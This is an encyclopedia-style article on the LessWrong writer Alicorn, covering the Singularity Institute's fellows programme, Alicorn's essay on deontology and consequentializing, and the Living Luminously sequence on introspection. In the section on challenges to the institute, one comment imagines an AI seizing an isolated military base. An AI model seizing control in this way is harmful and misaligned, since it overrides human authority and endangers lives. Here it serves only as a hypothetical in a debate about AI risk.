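# Alicorn's account of their background and role in early LessWrong and the Singularity Institute

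## LessWrong, the Singularity Institute and Alicorn's part in them

Alicorn is the handle of a writer on LessWrong, a community blog about human reasoning and how to improve it. Alicorn was active there from the site's first year, 2009, and is best known for a series of essays on self-knowledge published in 2010. Alicorn, who had studied philosophy, also wrote an essay for the site that year on deontology, the family of moral theories that judge an act by facts before or during it, such as promises, rights and intentions.

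LessWrong had close ties to the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and looked for volunteers among the forum's readers. Alicorn made their one public statement about leaving graduate school in April 2010, when the institute was recruiting on the forum.

### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006. According to the EA Forum, its primary authors were Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute. "Bias" here had its psychological meaning of systematic errors in human judgement.

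In early March 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality". The site's first material was his posts from Overcoming Bias, which formed "sequences", or series of posts meant to be read in order. Scott Alexander, who later started the blog Slate Star Codex, soon became a regular contributor.

LessWrong readers voted posts and comments up or down, and the votes added up to a score called karma. Newcomers had to earn some karma in the comments before they could publish their own posts. Many contributors used handles, so signing only as "Alicorn" was not unusual. The LessWrong Wiki's *2009 Articles*, a list of that year's posts, includes titles by Yvain, steven0461, jimrandomh and pwno alongside Yudkowsky's.

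The site's first busy period lasted until about 2013, when Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction and Alexander to his own blog. By 2015 activity had fallen far below its peak. A full-time team relaunched the site on new software in late 2017, and activity recovered.

### The Singularity Institute

The institute (SIAI for short) took its name from the singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than people would begin to transform the world. Its staff thought that such machines could cause human extinction. They wanted "Friendly AI", an AI whose goals would remain good for people however capable it became. The institute also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and under that name it published *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of the two bloggers' arguments over how suddenly an AI might improve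 itself.

Yudkowsky was the most obvious link between the forum and the institute. He had founded LessWrong and worked for the Singularity Institute, and readers followed him from one to the other. *Travel diary, days 38-47* describes xuenay's 2010 interview with a long-time volunteer. A roommate had recommended a webcomic to the volunteer, which led him to Reddit, where he found Yudkowsky's articles on Overcoming Bias. He moved to LessWrong when Yudkowsky did, posted questions of his own and became one of the more highly ranked authors.

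Then Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, proposed a LessWrong meetup in the town where he was studying for a doctorate in physics. The next day she talked to him about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He recalled her arguing that, with billions of lives at stake, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the outcome has as much expected value as saving millions of lives for certain. He asked his department for a leave of absence, moved to the institute's house for the summer and stayed on.

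Work for the institute and the forum also overlapped. Volunteers at the house could spend their time improving the LessWrong wiki or writing LessWrong posts, and the former physicist set up a private copy of the forum's software so residents could discuss projects on it.

### The Visiting Fellows programme

Visiting Fellows were volunteers who stayed with the institute for a week to three months to learn and work on projects. The programme began in June 2009. That summer, according to Salamon (2009), 15 "Less Wrongers" gathered in a big house in Santa Clara, in the San Francisco Bay Area, with whiteboards and a set of projects for reducing existential risk. In her LessWrong post *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, published at the start of that December, she said the institute was now taking applications on a rolling basis, so people could come at any time of year.

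The projects Salamon listed included fellows' research on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and on anthropic inference, which asks what observers may conclude from the fact that they exist. Other fellows wrote academic papers on questions such as how quickly an AI's abilities might grow, or made popular articles and videos. The list also included The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors could assign probabilities to future events and software would calculate what those probabilities implied.

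In the LessWrong version, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Salamon mainly asked for the ability to get things done, a serious aspiration to rationality and a passion for reducing existential risk. A longer list of optional strengths included "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy", legal training, web design and experience managing people. She also wanted "cognitive diversity", meaning any difference from the typical LessWrong reader that might help a person notice what the others had missed. The institute covered room, board and, where necessary, airfare, but paid no other stipend.

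Salamon expected good candidates to hold back because they doubted that they were good enough, and she urged them to write anyway: "Let us be the one to say 'no'." Comments under her post support this. A software developer from Sweden, who had spent five weeks at the house that summer, recalled worrying beforehand that he lacked the talent to contribute. He went on to work on the Summit's website, The Uncertain Future and several papers. Other readers blamed a recruiting document that Yudkowsky had written in about 2002, which had led them to conclude that the institute needed only donors and genius programmers. Yudkowsky answered that the document described the final team that would program a Friendly AI, and that it needed updating. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he had assumed he "wasn't special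 enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow".

When a reader asked Salamon which skills to develop, she advised learning mathematics, physics, programming "or possibly analytic philosophy", because these subjects teach useful habits of thought. (Analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities, relies on close argument and exact definition.) She thought programming was perhaps the most useful of the four, since it also earns money.

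Salamon listed analytic philosophy again in May 2010, in *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, a last-minute call for that summer. This time it was "also a plus", along with mathematics, computer science and physics, for applicants with high analytic intelligence or some background in AI, probability or rationality. She also wanted people who had worked in start-ups, people who could build a community, and teachers and writers. Flights, room and board were again free. Applicants only had to send a résumé and a few sentences on their reasons for applying, and those who came for the summer would help at the Singularity Summit in August.

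Daily life at the house had little structure. xuenay, who was also a fellow, found this hard at first but came to prefer it. By then the residents had begun using a points system, which let people choose their own projects but indicated which would be most valuable. The volunteer xuenay interviewed thought the programme's main purpose was to make people more capable and more rational, and to start a community that would keep working on existential risk. He also thought it should get better at helping people be disciplined and organised.

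By the winter of 2010–11 the programme was leaving Santa Clara. A reader who hoped to visit in January 2011 asked on LessWrong, in *Where in the world is the SIAI house?*, whether it had gone to Berkeley, and learned that it was in temporary quarters while it moved to a more permanent location. Early in 2011 the institute discussed its finances with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011). The fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month, or more than a third of the institute's yearly spending of around $500,000. GiveWell's notes first list pay of $1,500 a month for every fellow, on top of room and board, but later list it for only three named people. The institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, $250,000 of it from the investor Peter Thiel.

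### A challenge to the institute's main claim

Salamon began her May 2010 list of reasons to apply by claiming that the institute was tackling "the world's most important task", shaping the singularity and averting human extinction. She added that so few people were working on it that one more could plausibly change the outcome.

In the comments under *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, one reader asked for a defence of this. They wanted to know whether the institute could have "justified confidence in exerting a positive influence on the future", and whether that influence outweighed whatever good the same resources could do in the present.

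Another commenter replied that nobody could give such a guarantee. The commenter thought it mattered more whether unfriendly AI threatened the human race and, if so, whether anyone else was dealing with it even semi-competently. The commenter called everyone else in the field a "dilettante on this question" who treated the ethics of AI as something to settle in passing. The institute's efforts might well fall short, the commenter said, but a good outcome could only be blind luck unless somebody took responsibility for the problem, and no other group came close to doing so.

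The reply is a reasonable argument that somebody should do the work. It leaves the second half of the question unanswered, because it includes no estimate of how much the institute could change the odds and no comparison with other uses of the money. The challenger admitted to having misread the institute's aims and not having looked at its introductory page, but still doubted that Friendly AI was a high priority. Any estimate of the danger would have to include political and economic factors, and the institute had not yet published its reports on those.

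The challenger then raised a harder objection, that the effects of an action become rapidly less predictable the further ahead one looks. Suppose the institute's warnings lead to regulation that prevents small accidents. People might then grow complacent and allow a large one, whereas an early "AI Chernobyl" would have frightened governments into effective controls. If that is possible, the institute could do harm by succeeding. The possibility also weakens the expected-value argument that Salamon had used in person, which multiplies billions of lives by a small chance of helping and assumes that the chance of doing damage is even smaller. The challenger suggested the humbler goal of finding out whether anyone can influence the far future at all.

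Someone else doubted the example and asked what disaster caused by a deliberating intelligence would be big enough to alarm governments without wiping out humanity. One answer was an AI that seizes an isolated military base, correctly judges that it can hold off conventional forces, but fails to foresee that a general will use a nuclear weapon. The exchange didn't settle the question, but it shows that the forum's readers argued publicly with the institute that was recruiting them.

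Outside the forum, GiveWell (2010) took a position between the two sides at the end of June. Its blogger wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame many people laughed the subject off, but that the institute was not "a strong opportunity for a donor to accomplish good". Two years later, GiveWell's co-director, Karnofsky, critiqued the institute at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past organisational competence, or mistakes that the institute had never clearly answered in writing.

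### Alicorn's own statements

Alicorn's first-person account of these months is only a few lines in *Ureshiku Naritai* (Alicorn, 2010), an April 2010 post about raising their happiness set point, the level of mood to which a person usually returns. One step was to treat their surroundings as something they could change if they had a strong enough reason. This sometimes had "unexpected and dramatic consequences". For example, Alicorn decided that graduate school was no longer compatible with being happy, dropped out in the middle of a semester "as soon as I had something promising to switch to", and moved across the country. They wrote that this had "excellent effect".

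Alicorn first made up their mind about graduate school, then waited until there was an alternative, and left without waiting for the end of term. They mentioned the move in a parenthesis, as an illustration, and did not say which university they left, where they went or what the promising thing was. They did not mention the Singularity Institute in the post. The institute was taking fellows all year round at the time and paying their airfare, so a fellowship would fit the dates, but so would a job or many other plans.

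No known first-person statement by Alicorn describes how they came to Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, any official role on the site, or a Visiting Fellowship.

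## Philosophy training and the 2010 essay on deontology

Alicorn published *Deontology for Consequentialists* on LessWrong on 30 January 2010. In the first footnote, they apologised for hedging everything they said about consequentialism in general, explaining that they had taken "a course on weird forms of consequentialism" and now added caveats compulsively. They did not say where or at what level they took the course. That April they told readers that they had left graduate school.

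The course influenced the essay. Alicorn thought people have to learn the word "consequentialism" by familiarity, because any definition will leave out some theory that most people would count as consequentialist. To show how many parts even the best-known version has, they gave classic utilitarianism a fuller name, "actual direct maximizing aggregative total universal equal-consideration agent-neutral hedonic act consequentialism". Consequentialists disagree about each of these adjectives. "Total", for example, means adding up everyone's welfare instead of averaging it, and "hedonic" means that welfare consists of pleasure and freedom from pain. Alicorn found it odd that people sometimes defend such a theory as simple.

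Alicorn also used the ordinary tools of analytic philosophy, such as the distinction between what a word means and what it happens to apply to. Later in 2010 they borrowed the term "luminosity" from the philosopher Timothy Williamson.

### A test based on time

Alicorn wrote the essay for consequentialists who found deontology baffling. Alicorn thought these readers looked for a consequence behind every moral claim, and so mistook deontology for a botched version of their own view. To correct this, Alicorn suggested asking when the facts behind a moral judgement occur. A consequentialist judges an act by what happens after it, while a deontologist judges it by facts from before or during it.

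Alicorn listed six kinds of fact that a deontologist might use, and said that there could be others:

- what the agent believes, or what it would be reasonable for someone in the agent's position to believe, such as that the act will have a certain result
- the type of act it is, such as murder, theft or lying
- past events, such as a promise or a vow
- counterfactuals, such as what would happen if other people did the same kind of thing more often than they do
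- features of the people affected, including their rights, their preferences and their relationship to the agent
- the agent's intentions, including whether the agent acted deliberately or by accident

The counterfactuals concern imagined results rather than results of the act in question, although they look the most like consequences. A person who refuses to cheat because of what would happen if everybody cheated, for example, isn't predicting that everybody will.

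Alicorn limited the comparison to theories that evaluate individual acts rather than rules. They also excluded expected utility theories, on which the right act is the one with the highest total value when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. Alicorn thought that, on some readings, these theories overlap with deontology so much that they are not really consequentialist. The timing test shows why, since the probabilities depend on what the agent knows when acting, and so the act is already right or wrong before it has any results.

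This is a large exclusion for an essay on LessWrong. Salamon's case for working on existential risk, for instance, rested on expected value. Alicorn accepted that nobody can predict effects perfectly, so even someone who cares only about actual results has to rely on expected ones. The test therefore works better for theories of what makes an act right than for identifying how a particular person makes decisions.

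Deontologists also have to make decisions under uncertainty. In *Duty and Doubt*, the philosopher Seth Lazar says they have been slow to address the subject, no doubt because standard decision theory looks so much like consequentialist moral reasoning. He argues that the central tenets of simple decision theory should not deter them. If he is right, someone can calculate with probabilities and still be a deontologist, for instance by asking how large a risk of breaking a promise is acceptable.

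### The consequentialist doppelganger

Some consequentialists would answer that they can absorb any rival theory. As Alicorn described it, they take a non-consequentialist theory, ask what the world would look like if one followed it, and then adopt the principle that one ought to bring that world about. Alicorn called the resulting theory a "consequentialist doppelganger".

Suppose X is the rule that people must keep their promises, and you have promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. If you followed X, you would carry boxes on Saturday. The doppelganger therefore requires you to bring about a world in which you carry boxes on Saturday. You do the same thing under either theory, and Alicorn claims that the two will match for every other act as well. Philosophers call such theories extensionally equivalent.

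Alicorn denied that this makes them the same theory, and used an example from biology to explain why. A "renate" is a creature with kidneys. Suppose that every creature with kidneys has a spine, and vice versa. (Alicorn thought this might be true, but couldn't tell from Wikipedia.) You could then identify every renate by looking for a spine, but "renate" would still mean a creature with kidneys, and a rabbit would be a renate because of its kidneys, not its spine. Similarly, a deontologist's reason for permitting an act is not what the act brings about, even if some theory about outcomes would permit exactly the same acts. The example adapts a standard one, which W. V. Quine made famous, about creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys.

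The analogy is imperfect. If spines and kidneys always go together, that is an accident of evolution, and we can easily imagine a creature with kidneys but no spine. The doppelganger is supposed to agree with X in imaginary cases as well as real ones. Alicorn's point doesn't depend on this difference, because properties that must occur together can still be distinct. Every possible triangle has three angles and three sides, but having three angles is not the same property as having three sides.

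### Lying, and a harm that both sides foresee

Alicorn then imagined a consequentialist hearing a deontologist say that lying is wrong. The consequentialist silently supplies their own reason, which is that they value other people having true beliefs and lies tend to reduce the number of true beliefs people have. By this reasoning, the consequentialist should lie if the listener were sure to believe the opposite of whatever they said, or if only a lie could save something more valuable. But they conclude that in practice they will never be certain enough of either to take the risk.

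The deontologist need not be thinking about any of this. They may think that people have a right to the truth, or that they once swore to be honest. They may not care whether anyone would believe the lie. They might even keep to the rule "though the world burn around them for want of a fib".

A small addition can change a reason from deontological to consequentialist, or back, without changing what the person does. Alicorn showed this with a deliberate caricature, someone who refuses to lie because voices in their head forbade it. This reason is deontological because the voices spoke before any lie. If the person adds that the voices will blow up Santa's workshop when disobeyed, the reason becomes consequentialist, because the explosion would come afterwards. Adding a promise to the reindeer not to get them blown up makes it deontological again, and adding a fear that the reindeer's ghosts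 will take revenge for a broken promise makes it consequentialist once more.

The test is hardest to apply when the deontologist also talks about consequences. Alicorn imagined a man and a woman watching somebody who is about to act. Both predict that the act will cause some harm, and both call it wrong. The man is a consequentialist, so it is enough for him that the harm will happen and is bad. The woman is a deontologist, so she also considers what the agent knows. If the agent foresees the harm, the act may be wrong because the agent intends the harm or is neglecting a duty to prevent it. If the agent does not foresee it, she asks whether they should have, since someone who neglected a duty to find out may be responsible for the damage.

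A cook is about to serve a dish containing nuts to a guest with a nut allergy. If the cook knows about the nuts or did not read the label, the two observers agree that serving the dish is wrong. But if the cook checked the label carefully and the supplier had printed the wrong one, a consequentialist who goes by actual results must still call the act wrong. The deontologist can no longer object that the cook knew about the nuts or failed to check. Alicorn did not take the case this far, but it shows that the observers' different reasoning can lead them to different verdicts.

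### "Beginner's ethics" and other objections

The essay drew 255 comments. One commenter called deontology a kind of "beginner's ethics". The commenter argued that people fall back on rules that usually work because they cannot calculate all the effects of their actions, and that deontologists then mistake those rules for basic principles. The commenter was guessing how people become deontologists and did not mean that deontologists consciously think this way. The commenter later marked the comment as no longer endorsed.

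Another reader replied that choosing rules because they usually have good results is rule consequentialism, a different theory. The commenter answered that the process would be mainly unconscious, like picking up any other deep preference in childhood. That answers the objection about definitions, but it turns the criticism into a claim about psychology, and how a person acquired a belief does not settle whether it is true.

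In a further reply, a reader applied the same explanation to consequentialists' values. Joy, curiosity and love are probably also rules of thumb, which evolution favoured because they helped our ancestors reproduce. If a useful origin doesn't discredit valuing love for its own sake, it doesn't discredit valuing honesty for its own sake either. The reader called the original remark "an interesting observation, not a devastating criticism", which seems right.

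A commenter who taught people to switch off feelings left over from childhood rules was harsher. They thought deontologists feel bad about breaking a rule and take the feeling as evidence that the rule is true. The commenter acknowledged that they might be missing the point entirely. When someone asked whether emotion was driving their reaction, they admitted some frustration at not understanding the idea, and later wrote that they had dismissed deontology as nonsense without really looking for common ground.

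Two exchanges bore more directly on the timing test. One reader asked whether consequentialism could cope with time travel, since the laws of physics look much the same in both directions of time. A consequentialist replied that it could. They had preferences about the past as much as the future, but attended only to the future because they didn't know how to affect anything else. Their rule was to choose the act A that gives the highest value of utility(what happens if I do A), which does not require the outcomes to come after the act. If the reply is correct, the order of events is only a convenient sign of whether an act is right because of its outcomes or for some other reason.

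Another commenter proposed a classification that doesn't refer to time. In it, consequentialists start by calling possible worlds good, deontologists start with acts, and virtue ethicists start with people. All three call worlds, acts and people "good", but they disagree about which comes first. This classification fits Alicorn's examples well and avoids the problem with time travel.

### Consequentializing

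Philosophers had been discussing theories much like the doppelganger for years, and call the method of building them "consequentializing". James Dreier gave a general recipe in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), which is to treat the outcome as including anything a moral theory considers relevant to whether an act is right. For example, if breaking promises is wrong, a world in which you have broken one is worse for that reason.

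The recipe needs one adjustment. Suppose your theory forbids you to lie even to stop two other people from lying. If all lies are equally bad, one lie is better than two, so you ought to lie. To get the right verdict, your own lie has to count as worse, from your point of view, than other people's lies. Each person then has their own ranking of outcomes, which philosophers call agent-relative.

Douglas Portmore defended consequentializing in *Consequentializing Moral Theories* (2007). He saw it as a way to build a better theory, one that keeps the attractive idea that bringing about the best available outcome cannot be wrong but avoids the verdicts that make utilitarianism hard to accept. He did not conclude that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are identical, because they can still explain an act's wrongness differently, a point Alicorn made with the example of spines and kidneys.

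In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown argued that the method cannot turn every moral theory into a form of consequentialism. If it could, he reasoned, calling a theory consequentialist would tell us nothing about it. He derived three conditions from the idea of maximising the good. The first, agent neutrality, requires the same ranking of outcomes for everyone, which rules out the adjustment for your own lies. The second is that there are no moral dilemmas, so some permissible option always exists. The third, which he called dominance, concerns how verdicts in different choices must fit together. For each condition, Brown found moral theories that violate it.

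Dilemmas are a problem for Alicorn's doppelganger too. Suppose you have promised to be in two places at noon, and breaking either promise is wrong under theory X. You cannot follow X, so the question of what the world would look like if you did has no answer.

Motives pose a deeper problem for Alicorn's concession that a doppelganger always agrees with its original. Two donors might give the same sum to the same charity, one out of kindness and one to show off, with the same later effects. A theory that judges motives can approve of one gift and condemn the other. If the "result" includes only what comes later, the doppelganger has to treat the gifts alike, so it no longer matches the original. If the result includes the donor's motive, the verdicts match again, but they now depend on a fact from the time of the act, which is a deontological reason under Alicorn's test. Alicorn therefore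 probably conceded too much, and did so unnecessarily, since the essay's main argument is that agreement would not be enough.

### Alicorn's own position

In the essay, Alicorn explained deontology without saying whether they accepted it. In a later LessWrong comment thread, they summed up their view for consequentialists: "I'm like a consequentialist with a cherry on top." We can tell the comment is Alicorn's because someone replying to it mentioned "your Luminosity vampires", and *Luminosity* is Alicorn's vampire novel.

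Alicorn divided practical reasoning into prudence and morality, which was the cherry. Alicorn thought prudence worked "more or less" as a consequentialist would expect, but morality did not. The two don't conflict in most situations. For example, eating a bowl of cereal is both prudent and right if you want cereal and can get it without violating anyone's rights. In Alicorn's view, consequentialists cared about prudence but not about what Alicorn called morality.

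Another participant asked about killing one innocent person to save five. Alicorn confirmed that this was a case of conflict and that not killing was morally right. The participant then asked what would change if the person to be killed sincerely preferred to die so that the five could live. Alicorn answered that the killing would then be acceptable, because the person who holds the right not to be killed need not exercise it. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why the verdicts differ. They differ because of the victim's consent, which precedes the act.

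Alicorn did not claim to always put morality first. Asked whether prudence could outweigh every moral concern if the stakes were high enough, they said they didn't know about all of them, and that some moral concerns were also prudential ones for them. They accepted that the cherry sometimes made them "a very bad consequentialist" and thought this was fine.

One reader answered that if the cherry led to deaths it was "evil incarnate", and that Alicorn should cut it out of themselves without mercy. Another did not want to abandon deontology entirely. They thought that refusing to sacrifice one life for five gave moral rules too much weight, but would not have called it wrong to do nothing if the ratio were 1.2 to one. A reply to this argued that the distress of breaking a moral rule has an upper limit, while the harm from keeping it may be far greater, and that a more consequentialist culture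 could make the distress easier to bear. That argument is reasonable if the killer's distress is the only objection to killing the one person, but Alicorn's objection was that the person has a right not to be killed.

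## The Living Luminously sequence and later writing

Alicorn's best-known work on LessWrong is *Living Luminously*, a sequence on how to find out what is going on in your own mind. The introduction and eight posts appeared between 17 March and 6 April 2010. Alicorn had written them all beforehand and released them at a pace that depended on readers' comments. Supplements followed, including *Ureshiku Naritai* in April and "Seven Shiny Stories", a set of short fictional examples, on 1 June.

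Alicorn granted that most people do little introspection and come to no obvious harm, but still recommended more of it. One reason was that minds are interesting. Another was that other people can treat you better if you can describe yourself accurately. Alicorn hates surprises, for example, and could explain to friends in some detail why they shouldn't turn up with wrapped presents. But the main reason was self-improvement. A bad habit is easier to interrupt early, and you can only do that if you know the steps that lead to it.

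### Two meanings of "luminous"

Alicorn called a mental state luminous if the person in it is also aware of being in it. The state might be an emotion, a memory, a belief or an "alief", which is a gut reaction that can contradict a belief, like fear of a monster in a film. The person's conclusions about the state must be accurate, so someone who sincerely reports being calm while seething is not in a luminous state of calm.

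In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson used the word for something more demanding. A condition is luminous in his sense if, whenever it holds, you are in a position to know that it holds. Many philosophers had assumed that feelings meet this standard. Williamson argued that they don't, using the example of a person who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. The person pays attention to how cold they feel all morning. Divide the morning into milliseconds, and consider three claims:

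1. At dawn, the person feels cold.
2. Whenever the person feels cold, they know that they feel cold.
3. If the person knows at one moment that they feel cold, they still feel cold a millisecond later.

The second claim follows if feeling cold is luminous, since the person is paying attention. The third rests on the idea that knowledge has to be reliable. The person can't tell one millisecond from the next, so they will be almost equally confident of feeling cold a moment later. If that later belief would be false, their present belief is true only by luck and so isn't knowledge.

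Together the claims imply that the person feels cold at noon, when they actually feel hot. The person feels cold at dawn, so they know it, so they feel cold a millisecond later, so they know that too, and so on until noon. Williamson kept the first and third claims and rejected the second, concluding that at some point in the morning the person must feel cold without being in a position to know it.

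This looks like the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand, which relies on the vagueness of "heap". Williamson replied that his argument would still work if "feels cold" had an exact cut-off, because it depends on people's limited powers of discrimination. In *Luminosity Regained* (2008), Selim Berker challenged the third claim. He argued that if feeling cold consists partly in being inclined to judge that you feel cold, the feeling and the knowledge might end at exactly the same moment.

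Alicorn pointed out that Williamson wrote about being "in a position to know" rather than knowing, and that he didn't quite restrict himself to mental states. Williamson's conclusion doesn't contradict the sequence, because he denied that we are guaranteed to know our own states, and Alicorn, who admitted to being not yet "perfectly luminous", never claimed such a guarantee. His example also concerns borderline moments, while Alicorn was interested in larger mistakes, such as failing to notice that you are angry.

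### The method

Alicorn started with outside information because they thought an untrained person's introspection was full of flattering errors. They advised readers to form first guesses about themselves by reading psychological research, taking personality tests and asking honest friends. Alicorn found it more useful to ask friends about a particular occasion, such as whether Alicorn had gone too far in a conversation, than to ask whether Alicorn was a jerk. Readers were then to keep the descriptions that sounded right and drop the rest, without rejecting any only because it was unflattering. They were also to look for times when they had acted against each description.

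Some readers objected that personality tests, like horoscopes, are vague enough to sound right to nearly everyone. That is a serious problem for a method that keeps the descriptions that sound right. Looking for counterexamples helps only when a description is specific enough to have some.

The next step, which Alicorn considered the most effective, is to track your affect (what you feel and think), behaviour and circumstances, or "ABC". Alicorn gave abandoned plans much less weight than completed actions, because people remember their good intentions selectively. In "Seven Shiny Stories", a factory worker called Tony tracks his ABC for a week because he is too drained to meet his quota. He feels worst on days without breakfast, which he skips after staying up late. On those days he also works more slowly, so he is less tired in the evening and stays up late again. He begins running after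 easy days, falls asleep earlier and arrives at work with more energy.

In *Lights, Camera, Action!*, Alicorn discussed the regular practice of observing one's own thoughts. Important thoughts can be brief or rare, and a person whose mood follows the seasons may need a full year of observations. Looking at a thought also changes it, so some of the evidence has to come from memory, preferably very recent. Alicorn suggested setting a timer for every half hour or so, or using ordinary prompts such as someone asking "What's up?" In the accompanying story, Dot arranges to receive text messages at random times and notes what she is doing and feeling when each one arrives, much like the technique psychologists call experience sampling. She learns that she enjoys television less than she had thought and can't stand the person in the next cubicle.

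These observations are easily lost. In *The Spotlight*, Alicorn (2010) observed that a flash of unreasonable anger may last long enough to make you lash out but disappear before you discover how unreasonable it was. Alicorn therefore recommended writing your thoughts down, or drawing or singing them, and then analysing the result as if somebody else had produced it. Giving feelings consistent labels makes it easier to notice when they recur. The labels can be private inventions, such as "blortrath" for the feeling of having just dropped your ice cream.

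One reader tried this in the comments and was surprised by how much "this person" cared about other people's opinions. The reader's friends knew them as a clown who didn't mind ridicule. The reader decided that the clowning might be a front but that they needed a way to confirm it, which was sensible given only a few lines of writing. Another reader warned that pretending a stranger wrote the text can't make it neutral, because a biased person still recorded it.

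You then decide which of your thoughts and desires you endorse. Alicorn suggested asking whether a desire serves your larger goals, how you feel when it goes unsatisfied, and whether it would be easier to change the desire or the circumstances that frustrate it. One reader disagreed with this step because they wanted to understand the different parts of their mind rather than impose one part's goals on another. They had found that accepting their contradictions often made them more effective.

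For inner conflicts, Alicorn recommended treating yourself as several agents and letting them argue. Billy, another fictional character, can't decide whether to study in Australia. He names his competing motives, which include "Adventurer", "Academic", "Clingyness" and "Fear of Spiders". Academic points out that Billy's professor wants him to stay because he is her research assistant, Adventurer points out that America has dangerous spiders too, and Billy buys the ticket. A reader asked how anyone could tell whether this kind of theorising was like alchemy, which eventually led to chemistry, or like astrology, which led nowhere.

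The last post, "Lampshading", is about testing your models of yourself. Alicorn summarised it in the index as "When you have models, test them—but rig your experiments!" An earlier post had said that "Lampshading" would cover more about preventing unwanted behaviour, and rigging makes sense for that purpose. If you think hunger makes you snap at people, you can eat before a difficult meeting. But if the meeting goes well, you still don't know whether hunger is what makes you snap.

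### Raising a set point

A reader of *The Spotlight* complained that a sequence on self-knowledge contained little about its author. Alicorn replied that describing traits they liked would feel like bragging, and that the traits they disliked tended to be obsolete by the time Alicorn understood them, "because I can fix them". They still listed some successes. They said they were happier at "neutral" times than five years earlier, could often dismiss a useless bad mood within moments, and could make themselves sincerely like someone if they tried hard enough. The comment was popular, so Alicorn offered to write more. One reader asked to hear about failures as well, and another wanted to see Alicorn work on a problem they hadn't yet solved.

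The first result was *Ureshiku Naritai* (Japanese for "I want to become happy"), in which Alicorn described changing what they counted as a normal mood. On a scale of 1 to 10, they had usually been at about 2. Because they thought of 2 as normal, they waited for outside events to improve it. They therefore relabelled 2 as a problem that needed immediate action. Alicorn compared this to being told that your left foot has always been in pain, which is hard to believe when the foot feels the same as ever.

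The remedies had to be easy enough to use every time. Alicorn wore a favourite pair of socks on bad mornings, saved pictures of cute animals to look through, and went to bed early if they felt low in the evening. If one remedy failed, they made themselves try another so that they wouldn't conclude something was really wrong. They also reduced small, regular irritations. They rearranged their schedule to avoid waking to an alarm, and on a slow bus they reminded themselves that they couldn't control its speed and started planning the walk at the other end.

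The new normal was 5, which seemed ambitious but attainable. At 5 Alicorn described themselves as "fine" or "okay", where they might once have said "great", and they put off unpleasant tasks until they felt better. It was a good level for starting something that took more effort, such as artwork or a game of Dungeons & Dragons, to reach 6 or 7. They also kept track of boredom, hunger and tiredness, which could worsen a low mood or hide sadness.

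The idea that set points can move has some support in psychology. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (2006), a research review by Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Scollon, concluded that people's usual level of happiness can change, though people often return to it after good and bad events. Alicorn's case can't show which technique worked, because they changed many things at once, from their sleep to the people they spent time with, and also left graduate school and moved across the country. Their comparison with five years earlier relied on memory, and they had deliberately changed the words they used for their moods in the meantime.

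### Evidence and objections

In the introduction to *Living Luminously*, Alicorn gave three kinds of evidence that their self-knowledge was unusually good. Other people often couldn't answer questions about their own thoughts that seemed easy to Alicorn. Once Alicorn settled on a model of themselves, their later behaviour fit it "a majority of the time". Alicorn's conclusions about themselves also typically matched other people's impressions of them, "at least on some level".

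The first of these is weak, because an answer that comes easily may still be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They readily explained their choices, but none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Someone who can't explain a choice may know themselves no worse than someone who explains it fluently.

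The other two kinds of evidence are better because they involve an outside check. But Alicorn gave no record of the predictions, and being right more than half the time is not difficult for someone with regular habits. Comparing Alicorn's predictions with a close friend's would have been more informative. Alicorn acknowledged that the evidence was limited and warned that they might be "a walking, talking 'results not typical'". They had previously taught the techniques only by asking people individual questions in conversation, and didn't know whether written posts would work.

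One reader thought the method was already known as cognitive behavioural therapy, in which people learn to notice the thoughts that accompany their moods, test those thoughts and change what they do. The resemblance is strong, especially in *Ureshiku Naritai*. However, most of the evidence for the therapy comes from trials of structured programmes, often with a therapist who can challenge the patient's account, so it doesn't show that people can get the same results from a series of blog posts.

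Another reader said that introspection "can't be scientific by definition" and that they found it hard to measure their own improvement. Someone replied that only you can observe your thoughts, but you can use those observations to build a model of yourself, explain the model to others and test whether it predicts your behaviour. This is a good answer, but it leaves open whether introspection contributed anything, since you might make equally good predictions by watching what you do and ignoring what you think about it. A reader of the next post in the sequence recommended this approach.

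In the comments on *Lights, Camera, Action!*, a critic argued that psychologists had already tried introspection and failed, because their results depended on the theory that prevailed in their laboratory. The critic blamed the Gestalt psychologists, but this better describes an earlier generation trained by Wilhelm Wundt in Leipzig. In the early twentieth century, Oswald Külpe's laboratory in Würzburg reported thoughts that involved no mental images, while Edward Titchener's at Cornell traced thinking back to images and sensations. When another reader asked whether introspection was acceptable for someone who only wanted to become more rational, the critic said no, because they thought it was a good way to convince yourself that you had improved, whether or not you had.

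In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued more generally that people make large mistakes even about their current conscious experience, and even when they reflect carefully. For instance, people see a smaller area clearly than most of them assume. If they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they can't identify it until it is surprisingly close to the centre. Schwitzgebel also described sincerely looking for anger in himself and finding none, when he was in fact angry and his wife could see it in his face.

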